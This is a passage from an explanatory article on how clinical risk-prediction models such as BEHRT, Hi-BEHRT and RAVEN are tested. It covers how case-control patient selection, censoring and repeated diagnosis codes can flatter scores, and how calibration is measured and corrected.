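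ALADYNOULLI's developers describe its forecasts as complementing those of Delphi-2M. ALADYNOULLI groups related ICD-10 codes into diseases, while Delphi-2M predicts each three-character code separately, so the developers' notebook *R2* matches each grouped disease with Delphi-2M's results for all the codes it contains. The notebook uses forecasts with no gap before the diagnosis, the setting in which Delphi-2M benefits most from recent signs of illness, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead. ALADYNOULLI also uses genetic data that Delphi-2M did not receive, which could explain a higher score for ALADYNOULLI. Only a test with the same inputs and disease definitions would show whether the transformer itself makes forecasts more accurate.

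## How the test population can flatter a forecast

Before training a model, developers decide which patients to include, on what date to make each forecast and which codes count as the disease. These decisions affect how easy it is to tell future cases from everyone else, so a model can score well because its test was easy. Readers can't tell this from the score alone.

### Index dates chosen with hindsight

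For Hi-BEHRT, Li and colleagues first searched each patient's record for the disease. Patients with a diagnosis became cases, with a random index date one to five years before the first diagnosis. The others became controls, with a random index date that left at least five more years of records. Both groups needed at least three years of records before the index date.

Suppose a hospital first records Joan's heart failure in June 2013. Her index date could fall between June 2008 and June 2012. If instead she had no heart failure by the end of the data in September 2015, her index date would fall between 1999 and September 2010. A GP seeing Joan on 1 March 2010 could not apply either rule, because both depend on what her record will contain years later.

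The rules also leave out patients the GP would see. If Joan died of cancer in 2012 without heart failure, she could be a control only from an index date in 2007 or earlier, perhaps before her cancer was found. The controls also exclude people who fall ill more than five years after the forecast, who are probably among the hardest to distinguish from cases. If Joan were instead diagnosed with heart failure in June 2013, she would be a non-case for a five-year forecast made in 2005, but the study would never use that date because it counts anyone who ever gets the disease as a case.

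Leaving out early deaths can create a false warning sign. Suppose 100 people have advanced cancer. Five are diagnosed with heart failure one to five years later, and the other 95 die within five years without that diagnosis. The five can enter the data as cases, but none of the 95 can enter as controls at this stage of their illness. In the resulting data, every patient with advanced cancer would later be diagnosed with heart failure. A model that learned this pattern would also do well in validation, because the same rules select the validation patients.

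Calendar time is another possible clue. A control's index date cannot be later than September 2010, but a case's can be as late as September 2014, so every patient with an index date after September 2010 is a case. BEHRT and Hi-BEHRT do not take the date as an input, but records of drugs or tests that doctors had only recently started using could reveal it. The original CEHR-BERT does take the calendar date as an input.

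Cases and controls may also differ in the length of their histories. If a woman has records from 1995 to 2015 and stays free of the disease, her index date falls between 1998 and 2010, which gives the model nine years of history on average. If she is diagnosed at the end of 2015, her index date falls between 2010 and 2014, and the average is about 17 years. For a diagnosis in 2005, the average would be only about seven years, so the overall effect depends on when most cases are diagnosed. The published averages combine cases and controls, so it isn't clear from them which group had longer histories. If cases did, Hi-BEHRT could detect the difference better than models limited to the latest 256 entries.

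### Why 12.9% is not a stroke risk

In the stroke cohort, 224,442 of 1,730,828 patients, or about 13%, were cases. The cases come from up to 30 years of records, so this percentage is not the share of people who have a stroke within five years.

Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 years of records, nobody dies, and each year 0.5% of those still free of stroke have their first one. About 20 people have a stroke in the first four years and are excluded, because their records can't provide three years of history and a one-year gap before it. The 75 who have a stroke later all become cases, and the remaining 905 people become controls. Cases make up 7.7% of this dataset, although the five-year risk is only 2.5%.

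The definition of stroke also raises the figure, because it includes narrowed arteries in the brain and other cerebrovascular diseases. A model trained on this cohort would learn to predict an average risk of about 13%, which would be much too high for a general practice if the true five-year risk there were a few per cent.

### Temporal bias

A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and people who don't, then looks back at their histories. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that arises when such a study observes cases mainly at certain times before the diagnosis. The study then over-represents one stage in the development of the disease, usually a late one, when the signs are clearest. A doctor sees patients at every stage and doesn't know how far along they are.

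Their historical example is Lyme disease, which typically begins with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and later arthritis. The researchers who described it in the 1970s started with patients who had arthritis. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but missed the tick bite that came before it.

The same problem can make a risk factor look stronger than it is. INTERHEART, an international study, measured a blood protein called lipoprotein(a) in people who had just had a heart attack and in controls. It did not measure patients repeatedly before their heart attacks, so Yuan and colleagues simulated how levels might have risen beforehand and sampled the patients at random points in that period. With a gradual rise, the association with heart attacks was 17 to 64% as strong as in the original data. It came close to full strength only when the level jumped near the start and then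 stayed high. These results come from simulations, but records from 7,128 patients in Boston showed that a person's level does vary considerably between tests.

Yuan and colleagues used insurance claims from 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who did not, matched by age and postcode. They trained one set of models on a single month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. These models did well on other women sampled in the same way, but far worse when they used January records to predict births during the rest of the year. They classed many women who gave birth in October to December as controls with high confidence, because most of those women were not yet pregnant in January or had only just become pregnant. Models trained on January records did better at this realistic task, though not as well as the first set had done on its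 artificial one.

A recurrent neural network, a more complex model that reads events in order, beat logistic regression on the artificial task but did worse than it on the realistic one. Yuan and colleagues chose childbirth as an extreme case because its signs appear abruptly with pregnancy, while heart failure usually develops more gradually. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when a transformer beats a simple score in a case-control test.

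Temporal bias can also explain why studies disagree. A Spanish study in which participants reported on the past year found that people who consumed the most olive oil had fewer heart attacks, but an Italian study in which they reported on two years did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data from nearly 100,000 American nurses. The simulated studies with one-year periods reproduced the protective effect, but only 41% of those with two-year periods found a statistically significant one.

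Hi-BEHRT's design avoids the worst of this. One remedy Yuan and colleagues recommend is to randomly vary the time between the index date and the diagnosis, provided that the study looks back far enough to cover the disease's whole development. Li and colleagues varied it between one and five years and used the full record before the index date. If a disease occurs at a steady rate, real patients diagnosed in that period would also be spread fairly evenly across it. The bigger weakness is that the researchers selected controls who stayed alive, registered and free of the disease.

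### The same models at ordinary visits

Reps, Ryan and colleagues, in *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, measured how much a case-control design can mislead. They rebuilt two published case-control models, for dementia and type 2 diabetes, using American insurance claims. For each disease they also built a model with a cohort design, which starts from a visit and follows everyone forward. They then tested all four models on later data from 12.3 million people for dementia and 8.9 million for diabetes, predicting each patient's three-year risk at their first eligible visit.

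| | Dementia, case-control | Dementia, cohort | Diabetes, case-control | Diabetes, cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on held-out data from the same design | 0.657 | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.742 |
| AUROC at ordinary visits | 0.560 | 0.897 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| Average predicted risk at those visits | 23.95% | 0.70% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Observed risk | 0.84% | 0.84% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The diabetes case-control model's AUROC fell by 0.10 when it was tested at ordinary visits. There it ranked patients about as well as the cohort model, so its apparent lead had come from the test data. The dementia case-control model did badly because its developers had matched cases and controls by age, which prevented it from learning that dementia becomes more common with age. Both case-control models greatly overestimated risk because cases were too common in their training data.

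Reps and colleagues had also expected the lack of a clear index date to cause problems, but they saw no sign of this in either example. They used a form of logistic regression, so the results don't show how much a transformer would lose. Li and colleagues used no matching for Hi-BEHRT and tested it only on patients selected by the original rules.

Even a cohort design can produce a high score if it includes a wide range of ages. The dementia cohort model had an AUROC of 0.897 among all adults, but between 0.61 and 0.73 within five-year age groups. Much of its high overall score came from ranking older people as higher risk than younger ones. Hi-BEHRT's cohorts included everyone aged 16 and over, and heart failure is rare in young adults, so age probably contributed to its AUROC of 0.96 too.

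### A random index date and two million missing patients

In their 2022 comparison of BEHRT with QRISK3 and other scores, Li and colleagues instead picked a random index date in each patient's eligible record, removed people who already had the disease and looked forward five years. The date did not depend on the outcome, so a patient diagnosed with heart failure more than five years later counted as a non-case. Random dates also covered a wider range of ages and calendar years.

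But the researchers still used records from after the forecast date to decide which patients to keep. A patient diagnosed within five years was a case, and one with five full years of records and no diagnosis was a non-case. They excluded everyone else as censored. This removed about two thirds of the patients, partly because a random date often falls less than five years before the end of a record. In an eight-year record, for example, five eighths of the possible dates do.

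The table shows how the exclusion changes the apparent risk. The last two columns are calculations from the published counts.

| Disease | Eligible patients | Patients kept | Events among those kept | Events among all eligible | Rough survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 3,009,580 | 954,983 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Stroke | 2,972,045 | 983,086 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Coronary heart disease | 2,915,645 | 1,003,554 | 10.3% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

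About 31,500 of the patients kept in the test population were heart failure cases, which is 3.3% of those kept and 1.0% of everyone eligible. The 1.0% figure is too low as a five-year risk because it counts the two million excluded patients as non-cases, while leaving them out makes the 3.3% figure too high.

A survival estimate falls between the two because it counts each person for as long as the record lasts. Suppose the cases and the excluded patients were followed for two and a half years on average, and everyone else for five. Together they contribute about 9.8 million years of follow-up:

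$$\frac{31{,}500}{9.8 \text{ million}} = 0.32\% \text{ a year}, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.0032 \times 5} = 1.6\%$$

The true figure would be higher if most people left early. The calculation also assumes that those who left had the same risk as those who stayed, and it treats death as censoring. Still, the five-year risk of heart failure in this population was probably about half the cohort's figure.

### Whether the comparison survives

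Li and colleagues acknowledge that excluding censored patients makes the cohort less representative. They argue that the comparison between models is still valid, since every model was tested on the same patients. Most deep learning models could not handle censored patients, and excluding those patients gave the survival models and the classifiers nearly the same task.

The argument works for anything that affects all the models equally, such as the inflated event rate, but not for clues that only some of them can use. Advanced cancer can be such a clue, because people who died within five years stayed in the data only if they developed the disease being predicted first. BEHRT receives every diagnosis and drug in the record, so it could learn that signs of approaching death point to a case. The three established scores, QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN, do not use cancer as an input. The exclusion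 also removed the two million incomplete records that QRISK3's Cox model could have learned from.

The data also contain the calendar clue, because they ended in December 2015 and no non-case could have an index date after 2010. Li and colleagues also trained the models on index dates up to 2000 and tested them on dates from 2000 to 2010, which excluded the years when only cases could appear. BEHRT still ranked patients best, so the calendar clue cannot explain all of its lead. But this test, like the main one, left out people who died early.

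BEHRT may well be a better model than QRISK3, but how much better is uncertain. In the main test, its average precision for heart failure was 0.80, compared with 0.27 for QRISK3, and some of that gap could come from how the researchers selected patients. They could check this by keeping every patient in the test and using measures that account for censoring and death. Li and colleagues proposed turning BEHRT into a survival model as future work.

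### When a first code is not a first illness

Even with the right patients, the outcome label can be wrong, because the first diagnosis code may come long after the disease began. If Joan has been breathless for months and her GP has ordered a heart scan, a model that predicts heart failure is only reflecting the GP's suspicion. Reps and colleagues rebuilt a case-control diabetes model that used records up to the day before diagnosis. One of its predictors was sugar in the urine, which may be a symptom of diabetes the patient already had.

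Many developers therefore leave a blank period after the index date. For Hi-BEHRT, Li and colleagues ignored events in the first year because, they said, recorded dates are known to be inaccurate. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, the paper on the RAVEN model, also excludes patients diagnosed within a year of the forecast. This makes the test harder because it removes the cases with the most obvious signs.

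A blank period also changes what the forecast means. In the earlier example, Joan's five-year risk was 12%, including 1% for the first year. Without that year, the figure is 11%, and it applies only if she is still free of a diagnosis in March 2011, which her GP cannot know in March 2010. A safer approach is to include patients diagnosed in the first year and report their results separately.

The choice of codes also affects who counts as a case. Hi-BEHRT's stroke label includes codes for the after-effects of cerebrovascular disease, so a patient whose old stroke was recorded only through its after-effects could count as a new case. RAVEN's prostate cancer label includes a code for a personal history of the disease, and its dementia label includes mild cognitive impairment, which does not always lead to dementia. RAVEN's developers suggest requiring several matching codes, or confirmation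 from a laboratory test or prescription. Stricter labels would contain fewer false cases but could be harder to reproduce in another health system.

### Credit for repeating old diagnoses

Chronic diseases can also inflate the test scores of models that learn to predict everything in the next visit. Once a patient has diabetes, the code may reappear at visit after visit. If the test counts every repeat, a model can score highly by copying the code from the patient's record.

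RAVEN, which its developers trained on records from a New York health system, addresses this by giving repeated codes less weight during training. If a code has already appeared *c* times, its weight is

$$w = \max\left(\lambda^{c}, w_{\min}\right)$$

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 and *w*<sub>min</sub> is a lower limit. With *λ* = 0.5, a new diagnosis has a weight of 1 and one that has already appeared four times has a weight of 1/16, unless the limit is higher. Setting *λ* to 1 turns the correction off.

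The developers also measured the "on-time ratio", which is the share of people with a disease whose disease the model predicted no later than the first recorded diagnosis. For heart attacks, this ratio nearly doubled when *λ* fell from 1 to 0.25, but AUPRC over all events, including repeats, tended to fall. Choosing a model by this AUPRC would therefore have favoured one that gave less early warning.

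When the developers tested only first diagnoses, the correction made much less difference. With *λ* = 0.5, the average AUROC for seven diseases rose from 0.772 to 0.780 for two-year forecasts and from 0.751 to 0.752 for five-year forecasts. The two-year scores for dementia, knee osteoarthritis and heart attack each rose by about 0.02. The strongest correction lowered the five-year score for pancreatic cancer by 0.046, but that score was based on only 82 positive examples. Removing repeat diagnoses from the test therefore matters more than reducing their weight in training.

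RAVEN's test also shows that an event rate depends on whether researchers count forecasts or people. Many patients had forecasts made at several dates, so the test for heart failure within two years included 263,220 forecasts for 81,259 people. Heart failure followed 1.1% of the forecasts but occurred in 2.4% of the people.

For five-year heart failure, 4.2% of RAVEN's examples were positive, close to the 4.7% in Hi-BEHRT's cohort. Yet when RAVEN's developers trained a BERT model specifically for this task, its AUPRC was only 0.22, compared with 0.77 for Hi-BEHRT. Test design cannot explain the whole gap, because RAVEN's New York examples each contained only one year of history and the two health systems differ in many ways. But the gap is so large that it is unsafe to assume Hi-BEHRT would score anywhere near 0.77 on patients chosen without hindsight.

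### Rules for a fair test

Two tools help readers find such problems. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, including how the researchers selected patients, defined the outcome and handled missing data. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are likely to bias its results, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers using the 2019 version of PROBAST already had to check whether all exclusions were appropriate, whether the predictors would be available when a doctor used the model, and whether the analysis accounted for censoring, competing events and the sampling of controls.

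A well-reported study can still have a flawed design. Li and colleagues followed an earlier version of TRIPOD in their 2022 comparison and stated how many patients they excluded, so readers can work out how the exclusion affected the event rate. The exclusion would still count against their study in a PROBAST assessment, as the choice of controls would against the Hi-BEHRT study.

Reps and colleagues recommend defining the target population and the index date by something a doctor can recognise at the time, such as a patient's first visit in 2010 after at least a year of records and with no earlier diagnosis. They argue that researchers can restate any case-control prediction problem in this way. If developers train on a case-control sample, they should test the model on a cohort and correct its predicted risks. For Joan's forecast, a fair test could include everyone registered with a contributing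 practice on 1 March 2010 who had a year of records and no heart failure. People who later died or moved away would stay in the test, and the analysis would treat deaths as competing events and moves as censoring.

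## Whether predicted risks match what happens

When a GP compares Joan's 12% with a treatment threshold, the percentage itself has to be right, not only her place in the ranking. The papers on Hi-BEHRT, NEST and ORA do not check whether the predicted percentages are accurate, so readers can judge only how well those models rank patients.

### Levels of calibration

The least demanding check, called calibration-in-the-large, compares averages. If a model's forecasts for 1,000 people add up to 120 events, about 120 should occur. A model that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 12% would pass, so passing is weak evidence that any one forecast is accurate.

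A stricter check also looks at how widely the forecasts are spread. It fits a straight line between observed and predicted risks on the logit scale, which is the scale of the sum *z* that a transformer's last layer turns into a probability:

$$\text{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(\text{predicted risk}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept is easiest to interpret with the slope fixed at 1. A positive intercept then means the forecasts are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high.

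A straight line fitted to observed and predicted risks can miss errors that occur in only part of the range. For example, a model might be right at 5% and at 40% but give a forecast of 15% to people whose risk is really 25%. A calibration curve would reveal this error because it plots observed against predicted risk over the whole range. If calibration is perfect, 20 of every 100 people with a forecast of 20% have the event, and observed risk matches predicted risk at every other value too.

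Even a perfect calibration curve can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all have a forecast of 20%, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women have the event. The curve is exactly right at 20%, but the forecast is too low for the men and too high for the women. The strictest level of calibration requires forecasts to match event rates within groups, and in principle within every combination of characteristics. Researchers cannot check every combination, because in records with thousands of codes most combinations belong to a single patient, whose outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 20% was right.

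### Same ranking, different percentages

Suppose 1,000 patients at a heart clinic fall into three groups, and two models rank the groups by risk in the same order. The last two columns show attempts to correct Model B.

| Patients | Had the event | Model A | Model B | B after intercept correction | B after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 (10%) | 10% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 300 | 75 (25%) | 25% | 50% | 28% | 25% |
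| 100 | 50 (50%) | 50% | 90% | 77% | 50% |
| Total events | 185 | 185 | 300 | 185 | 185 |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.69, but only Model A is calibrated. Model B predicts 300 events where 185 occur, and it also exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

An intercept correction adds the same number to every patient's logit so that the average forecast matches the average outcome. For Model B the number is −0.96, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.38. This corrects the average, but the forecasts are still too spread out. The forecast for the 600 patients in the lowest group was right before the correction and is now too low, at 4%.

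Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, estimates both *a* and *b* from a separate sample of patients and uses the resulting line to adjust every forecast. Here *a* is −1.10 and *b* is 0.5, which brings all three groups to their observed risk. The fit is exact because the groups in this example lie on a straight line, and real data would not fit as closely. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can follow any curve that keeps rising, but it needs more patients to do so reliably.

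Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk as long as the slope is positive, so it cannot improve a model's AUROC. It also applies the same formula to everybody, so it will not help if a model overestimates risk for women and underestimates it for men by the same amount.

### Scores that put calibration in one number

The expected calibration error (ECE), common in machine learning, sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between forecast and outcome:

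$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k\,\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of patients in bin *k*, and *N* is the total number of patients. The barred letters are the share of patients in the bin who had the event and the bin's average forecast. Model A has an ECE of 0, and Model B has an ECE of 0.115.

The binned calibration error depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel out. Chance also increases it. In a bin of 100 patients who all have a true risk of 10%, a perfect forecast will differ from the observed share by about 2.4 percentage points on average. When a disease is rare, most patients have low forecasts with small gaps, so the average error can be small even if the forecasts are far off for the few patients near a treatment threshold. The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins with a smooth curve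 of observed risk and averages each forecast's distance from it. This avoids the choice of bins but requires a large test sample to estimate well.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.135 and Model B 0.170. Because the score rewards good ranking as well as good calibration, a single value can't show which of the two is at fault. It also depends heavily on how common the event is. If a share *r* of patients have the event, somebody who ignores the records and forecasts *r* for everyone earns

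$$r(1-r)$$

At the clinic, where *r* is 18.5%, forecasting that same risk for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.151. Model B scores worse, even though it ranks patients as well as Model A does. For an event that affects one person in a hundred, the constant forecast has a score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the forecast uses no information about individual patients.

### A Brier score of 0.019

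In *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients*, Pande, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 90 days of records to predict dialysis or end-stage kidney disease over the following two years. Of the 81,401 patients in their cohort, 1.10% had the outcome. The model's AUROC was 0.694 and its Brier score was 0.019, which they say suggests "reasonable calibration for rare-event prediction".

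Predicting a 1.10% risk for every patient would have scored 0.011 × 0.989 = 0.0109. The transformer scored 0.019, and lower is better, so by this measure its forecasts were worse than using no model. This comparison assumes that the outcome was about as common in the test set as in the whole cohort. Pande and colleagues split their data by time, so the rates could differ, but the constant forecast would do as badly as the transformer only if the test rate reached about 1.9%.

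Their other results also suggest that the model's outputs are not calibrated probabilities. They classed patients as high risk if the output was at least 0.883, the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall in the validation data. In the test set, 20.9% of these patients had the outcome, whereas at least 88.3% would have had it if the outputs were calibrated. The model found a group with about 19 times the average risk, which could be useful, but a doctor who read its output as a percentage would greatly overestimate their risk. The model also had a better Brier score than logistic regression, but logistic regression scored 0.138, which is not hard to beat.

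### Observed risk when patients leave

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who had the event, but censoring leaves this unknown for some patients. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a five-year risk of 12%. Six have the event in the first half of the period, 44 then move away, and three of the remaining 50 have it in the second half.

Counting the 44 as non-cases gives an observed risk of 9%, so the forecast seems too high. Leaving them out gives nine events among 56 people, or 16%, so it seems too low. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of getting through each part of the period among the people still under observation:

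$$1 - \frac{94}{100} \times \frac{47}{50} = 11.6\%$$

This is close to the forecast. Weights can make the same adjustment to the Brier score. Each of the 50 people who stayed counts 1.88 times, to stand in for those who left, and each of the six early events counts once. Both methods assume that people who leave have the same risk as similar people who stay.

If a forecast accounts for the chance of dying before developing the disease, the observed risk must do so too. Otherwise, a researcher would compare the correct forecast of 8.2% for the man in the earlier example with 9.5%, the figure that ignores death.

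### Training on too many cases

Developers often rebalance rare outcomes because a model can reach a low loss by giving nearly everyone a low risk. They may show the model more cases than there really are, or make each case count *w* times in the loss. The forecast that minimises the weighted loss for a patient with true risk *p* is then

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

Giving cases a weight of *w* in training multiplies their predicted odds, and those of non-cases, by *w*. In a cohort with an event rate of 1.1%, a weight of 90 makes cases and non-cases count equally. A patient at the average risk then gets a forecast of 50%, and one with a risk of 12% gets 92%. Pande and colleagues list weighting and extra sampling of cases among their methods for handling the rare outcome, and these probably explain part of their model's overestimates. If weighting is the only problem, subtracting log *w*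 from every logit corrects the forecasts.

Sampling cases and controls can also make predicted risks too high. If a developer keeps every case but only one in ten non-cases, the odds become ten times too high. Dividing the predicted odds by ten corrects this, but only if the non-cases were selected at random. Hi-BEHRT's developers chose controls using knowledge of what happened to patients later, so dividing the odds by a single number may not correct the model's predicted risks.

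Focal loss, another common remedy for rare outcomes, reduces the influence of patients for whom the model is already nearly right. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *q*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *q* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With γ = 2 and no other weighting, the forecast that minimizes this loss is about 31% when the true risk is 10%, and about 15% when the true risk is 1%. The forecast matches the true risk only at 50%. The forecasts are too close together as well as too high, with a calibration slope of about 2.7, so correcting the intercept is not enough. Platt scaling would remove most of the error.

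In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that predicts complications over two years from 39 routine blood tests. Their data came from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer. They trained the model using focal loss with γ = 2 and extra weight for rare diagnoses. For comparison, they gave logistic regression and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, counts of how often each test's results fell in each range, without the order or timing.

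The transformer ranked patients better for six of eight groups of outcomes. Its AUROC for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for logistic regression, but for kidney disease both scored 0.74. The researchers then applied Platt scaling to all three models, separately for each group of outcomes. After this adjustment, the transformer was no better calibrated than the other two models. In plots with ten bins, the three models' results nearly overlapped and lay close to the ideal line, apart from slight overestimates at the highest risks.

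This is expected if the scaling worked. A forecast that gives every case the same risk, equal to the overall event rate, is also calibrated, so a useful model must rank cases well in addition to being calibrated. For the rarer outcomes, the plots would have revealed only large differences between predicted and observed risk. The test set had 1,579 blood-test sequences from 390 patients, or about 158 sequences per bin. Only 21 sequences preceded a myelodysplastic syndrome, an average of about two per bin.

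Platt scaling also had to correct an error that came from the way Lübberstedt and colleagues calculated risk for groups of diagnoses, rather than from training. They used the highest risk of any diagnosis in a group as the risk for the whole group. If a patient has a 10% risk of each of two unrelated infections, this method gives 10%, but the chance of getting at least one is 19%.

### Overfitting and the size of the sample

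A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data. Suppose four of the five training patients with an uncommon code happen to develop heart failure. The model may give the next patient with that code a very high risk, even though the code is a poor predictor of heart failure. Similarly, codes that happen to appear only in healthy patients can make forecasts too low. High forecasts are then too high and low ones too low, so the calibration slope falls below 1.

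On real data, researchers can only estimate such errors from outcomes, because nobody knows a patient's true risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, instead simulated patients whose true risks he had set. He registered the analysis plan before the main run. The study tested three tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, which are transformers pre-trained on simulated tables. They take in a whole table of patients with known outcomes and return risks for new patients without further training. They do not process dated sequences of codes, so the results apply only indirectly to models like BEHRT.

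The main comparison was with FLIC, a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. With 200 training patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, a clear sign of overfitting. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes were slightly above the ideal of 1, between 1.02 and 1.19, across training samples of 200 and 500. Its advantage mostly disappeared with larger samples. The average distance between predicted and true risk was equivalent for the two models in 44 of the 48 main scenarios. TabPFN-3.5 was closer to the true risk in the other four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%.

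Ebrahim also counted how often a model was "weakly calibrated", meaning its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points for the rarest event), its intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its slope was within 0.1 of 1. The table gives the share of simulated 3,000-patient training samples that produced such a model.

| Model | Event rate 3% | Event rates 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
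| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–39% |

A developer with 3,000 patients and a sound method could therefore still produce a poorly calibrated model, especially for a rare disease. This was true of logistic regression even when the simulated risks followed exactly the form it assumes. Databases the size of CPRD have far more patients, but transformers also have far more parameters to fit, and the simulation had at most 30 predictors.

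TabICLv2's poor result comes largely from one setting. The model divides every logit by a "temperature" of 0.9 before turning it into a probability, which makes all forecasts more extreme and gives a slope of about 0.9. When Ebrahim set the temperature to 1.0 for samples of 3,000 patients with an event rate of 10%, the share that passed rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. The setting hardly changes how patients are ranked, so a developer who checks only AUROC would not notice the problem.

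The foundation models compared more favorably with FLIC in a thousand further designs with randomly drawn settings. Each model had a clearly smaller calibration error than FLIC in 25 to 38% of these designs, mostly those with small samples and many predictors, and no model had a clearly larger error in any of them.

### How many patients a repair needs

Recalibration is also fitted to data, so it too can overfit. In one scenario with 500 training patients, TabPFN-3.5's predictions differed from the true risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Recalibrating them with Platt scaling on 100 local patients raised this error to 3.5 points, while using 500 local patients left it about the same or slightly lower. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, performed worst at both sample sizes.

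Recalibration helped most when the original model was poor. When FLIC had only 200 training patients, recalibrating it on 500 patients cut its error for a 3% event from 1.9 to 0.8 points. But when FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 already had 3,000 training patients from the same population, recalibration increased their error by 0.4 to 1.1 points, because the small new sample added more error through noise than it removed.

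All the models, however, forecast poorly when the event rate changed. Ebrahim also used real data from a stroke trial in an exploratory analysis. The models learned from a population in which 80% of patients died or became dependent, then made forecasts for one in which 55% did. Their average error was 20 to 22 percentage points. Recalibration with 500 local patients reduced it to between 1.4 and 2.3 points.

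Statistical tests do not reliably show whether a model needs repair. Among tests that use only forecasts and outcomes, the best detected an average error of one percentage point about 40% of the time and an average error of five points 98% of the time. A test may find no error simply because it included too few patients.

### When good models disagree about one patient

Calibration is a property of groups. Two models can both be calibrated and still give the same person very different risks, because they group people differently. Suppose 400 people fall into four equal groups:

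| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 2% | 10% |
| Smokers | 10% | 18% |

Two models can have the same AUROC and be right on average, yet predict different risks for the same person. Suppose one model uses only smoking status and correctly predicts an average risk of 14% for smokers and 6% for non-smokers. The other uses only blood pressure and correctly predicts an average of 14% for people with high readings and 6% for everyone else. A smoker with normal blood pressure gets 14% from the first model and 6% from the second, so only the first puts them above a 10% treatment threshold.

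Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, looked for such disagreements in the records of 3.66 million CPRD patients. (This is a Manchester group, not the team that built Hi-BEHRT.) They compared 19 models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, including QRISK3, random forests and neural networks. All except the older Framingham score used QRISK3's predictors. The models had C-indexes of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03. For patients whom QRISK3 put at 9.5 to 10.5%, other models gave these ranges:

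| Model | Predicted risk for the same patients |
|---|---|
| Random forest, first software package | 2.9–9.2% |
| Random forest, second package | 3.1–9.3% |
| Neural network | 2.4–7.2% |
| Logistic regression | 2.2–5.8% |

Of the 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5% with QRISK3, 57.8% fell below it when the researchers used another model.

Some of this is miscalibration. Every range in the table lies below QRISK3's figure because these models treated people who left early as if they had stayed free of disease for ten years. Their calibration plots, which allowed for censoring, showed predicted risks below the observed ones. This did not show in the Brier scores, which were nearly identical. The abstract's description of the models as having "similar calibration" is therefore too generous, and the 57.8% figure exaggerates how much well-calibrated models would disagree.

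But the random forest spread patients at 10% between 2.9% and 9.2%, whereas a shared bias would have moved them all to roughly the same lower figure. When Li, Sperrin and colleagues removed censored patients from the data, the predicted risks changed but the variation between models did not. Adding predictors did not reduce the variation either. The models differed most for high-risk patients, for whom the treatment decision matters most.

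QRISK3's forecasts also do not account for differences between general practices. Across practices in CPRD, the rate of first cardiovascular events varies from 0.4 to 1.3 per 100 patient-years, but the score has no input for the practice. Adding a term for each of 392 practices, estimated from 3.6 million patients, multiplies the hazard by about 0.7 to 1.4, depending on the practice. With this term included, patients whose risk QRISK3 puts at 10% have risks from 7.2% to 13.7%, leaving out the most extreme 5%. About a quarter of patients with QRISK3 forecasts between 10.5% and 11.5% drop below 10%.

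The extra term hardly changes the usual measures. The C-index rises from 0.850 to 0.852, and the Brier score stays at 0.067. Chance explains very little of the variation between practices, since simulated data with no real differences between them produced less than a tenth of the spread. However, the term may partly reflect how practices keep records. Body mass index was missing for 18.7% of patients in one practice and 60.1% in another, and a practice that codes fewer heart attacks will appear to have healthier patients. Because of the variation between practices, a 10% risk that is accurate for the country could be wrong for Joan's practice.

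### What an uncertainty estimate can express

A transformer's estimate that Joan has a 12% risk of heart failure reflects uncertainty about whether she will be among the 12 in 100 who develop it. The estimate doesn't show how well the data support the 12% figure, since the model may have been trained on thousands of records like hers or almost none.

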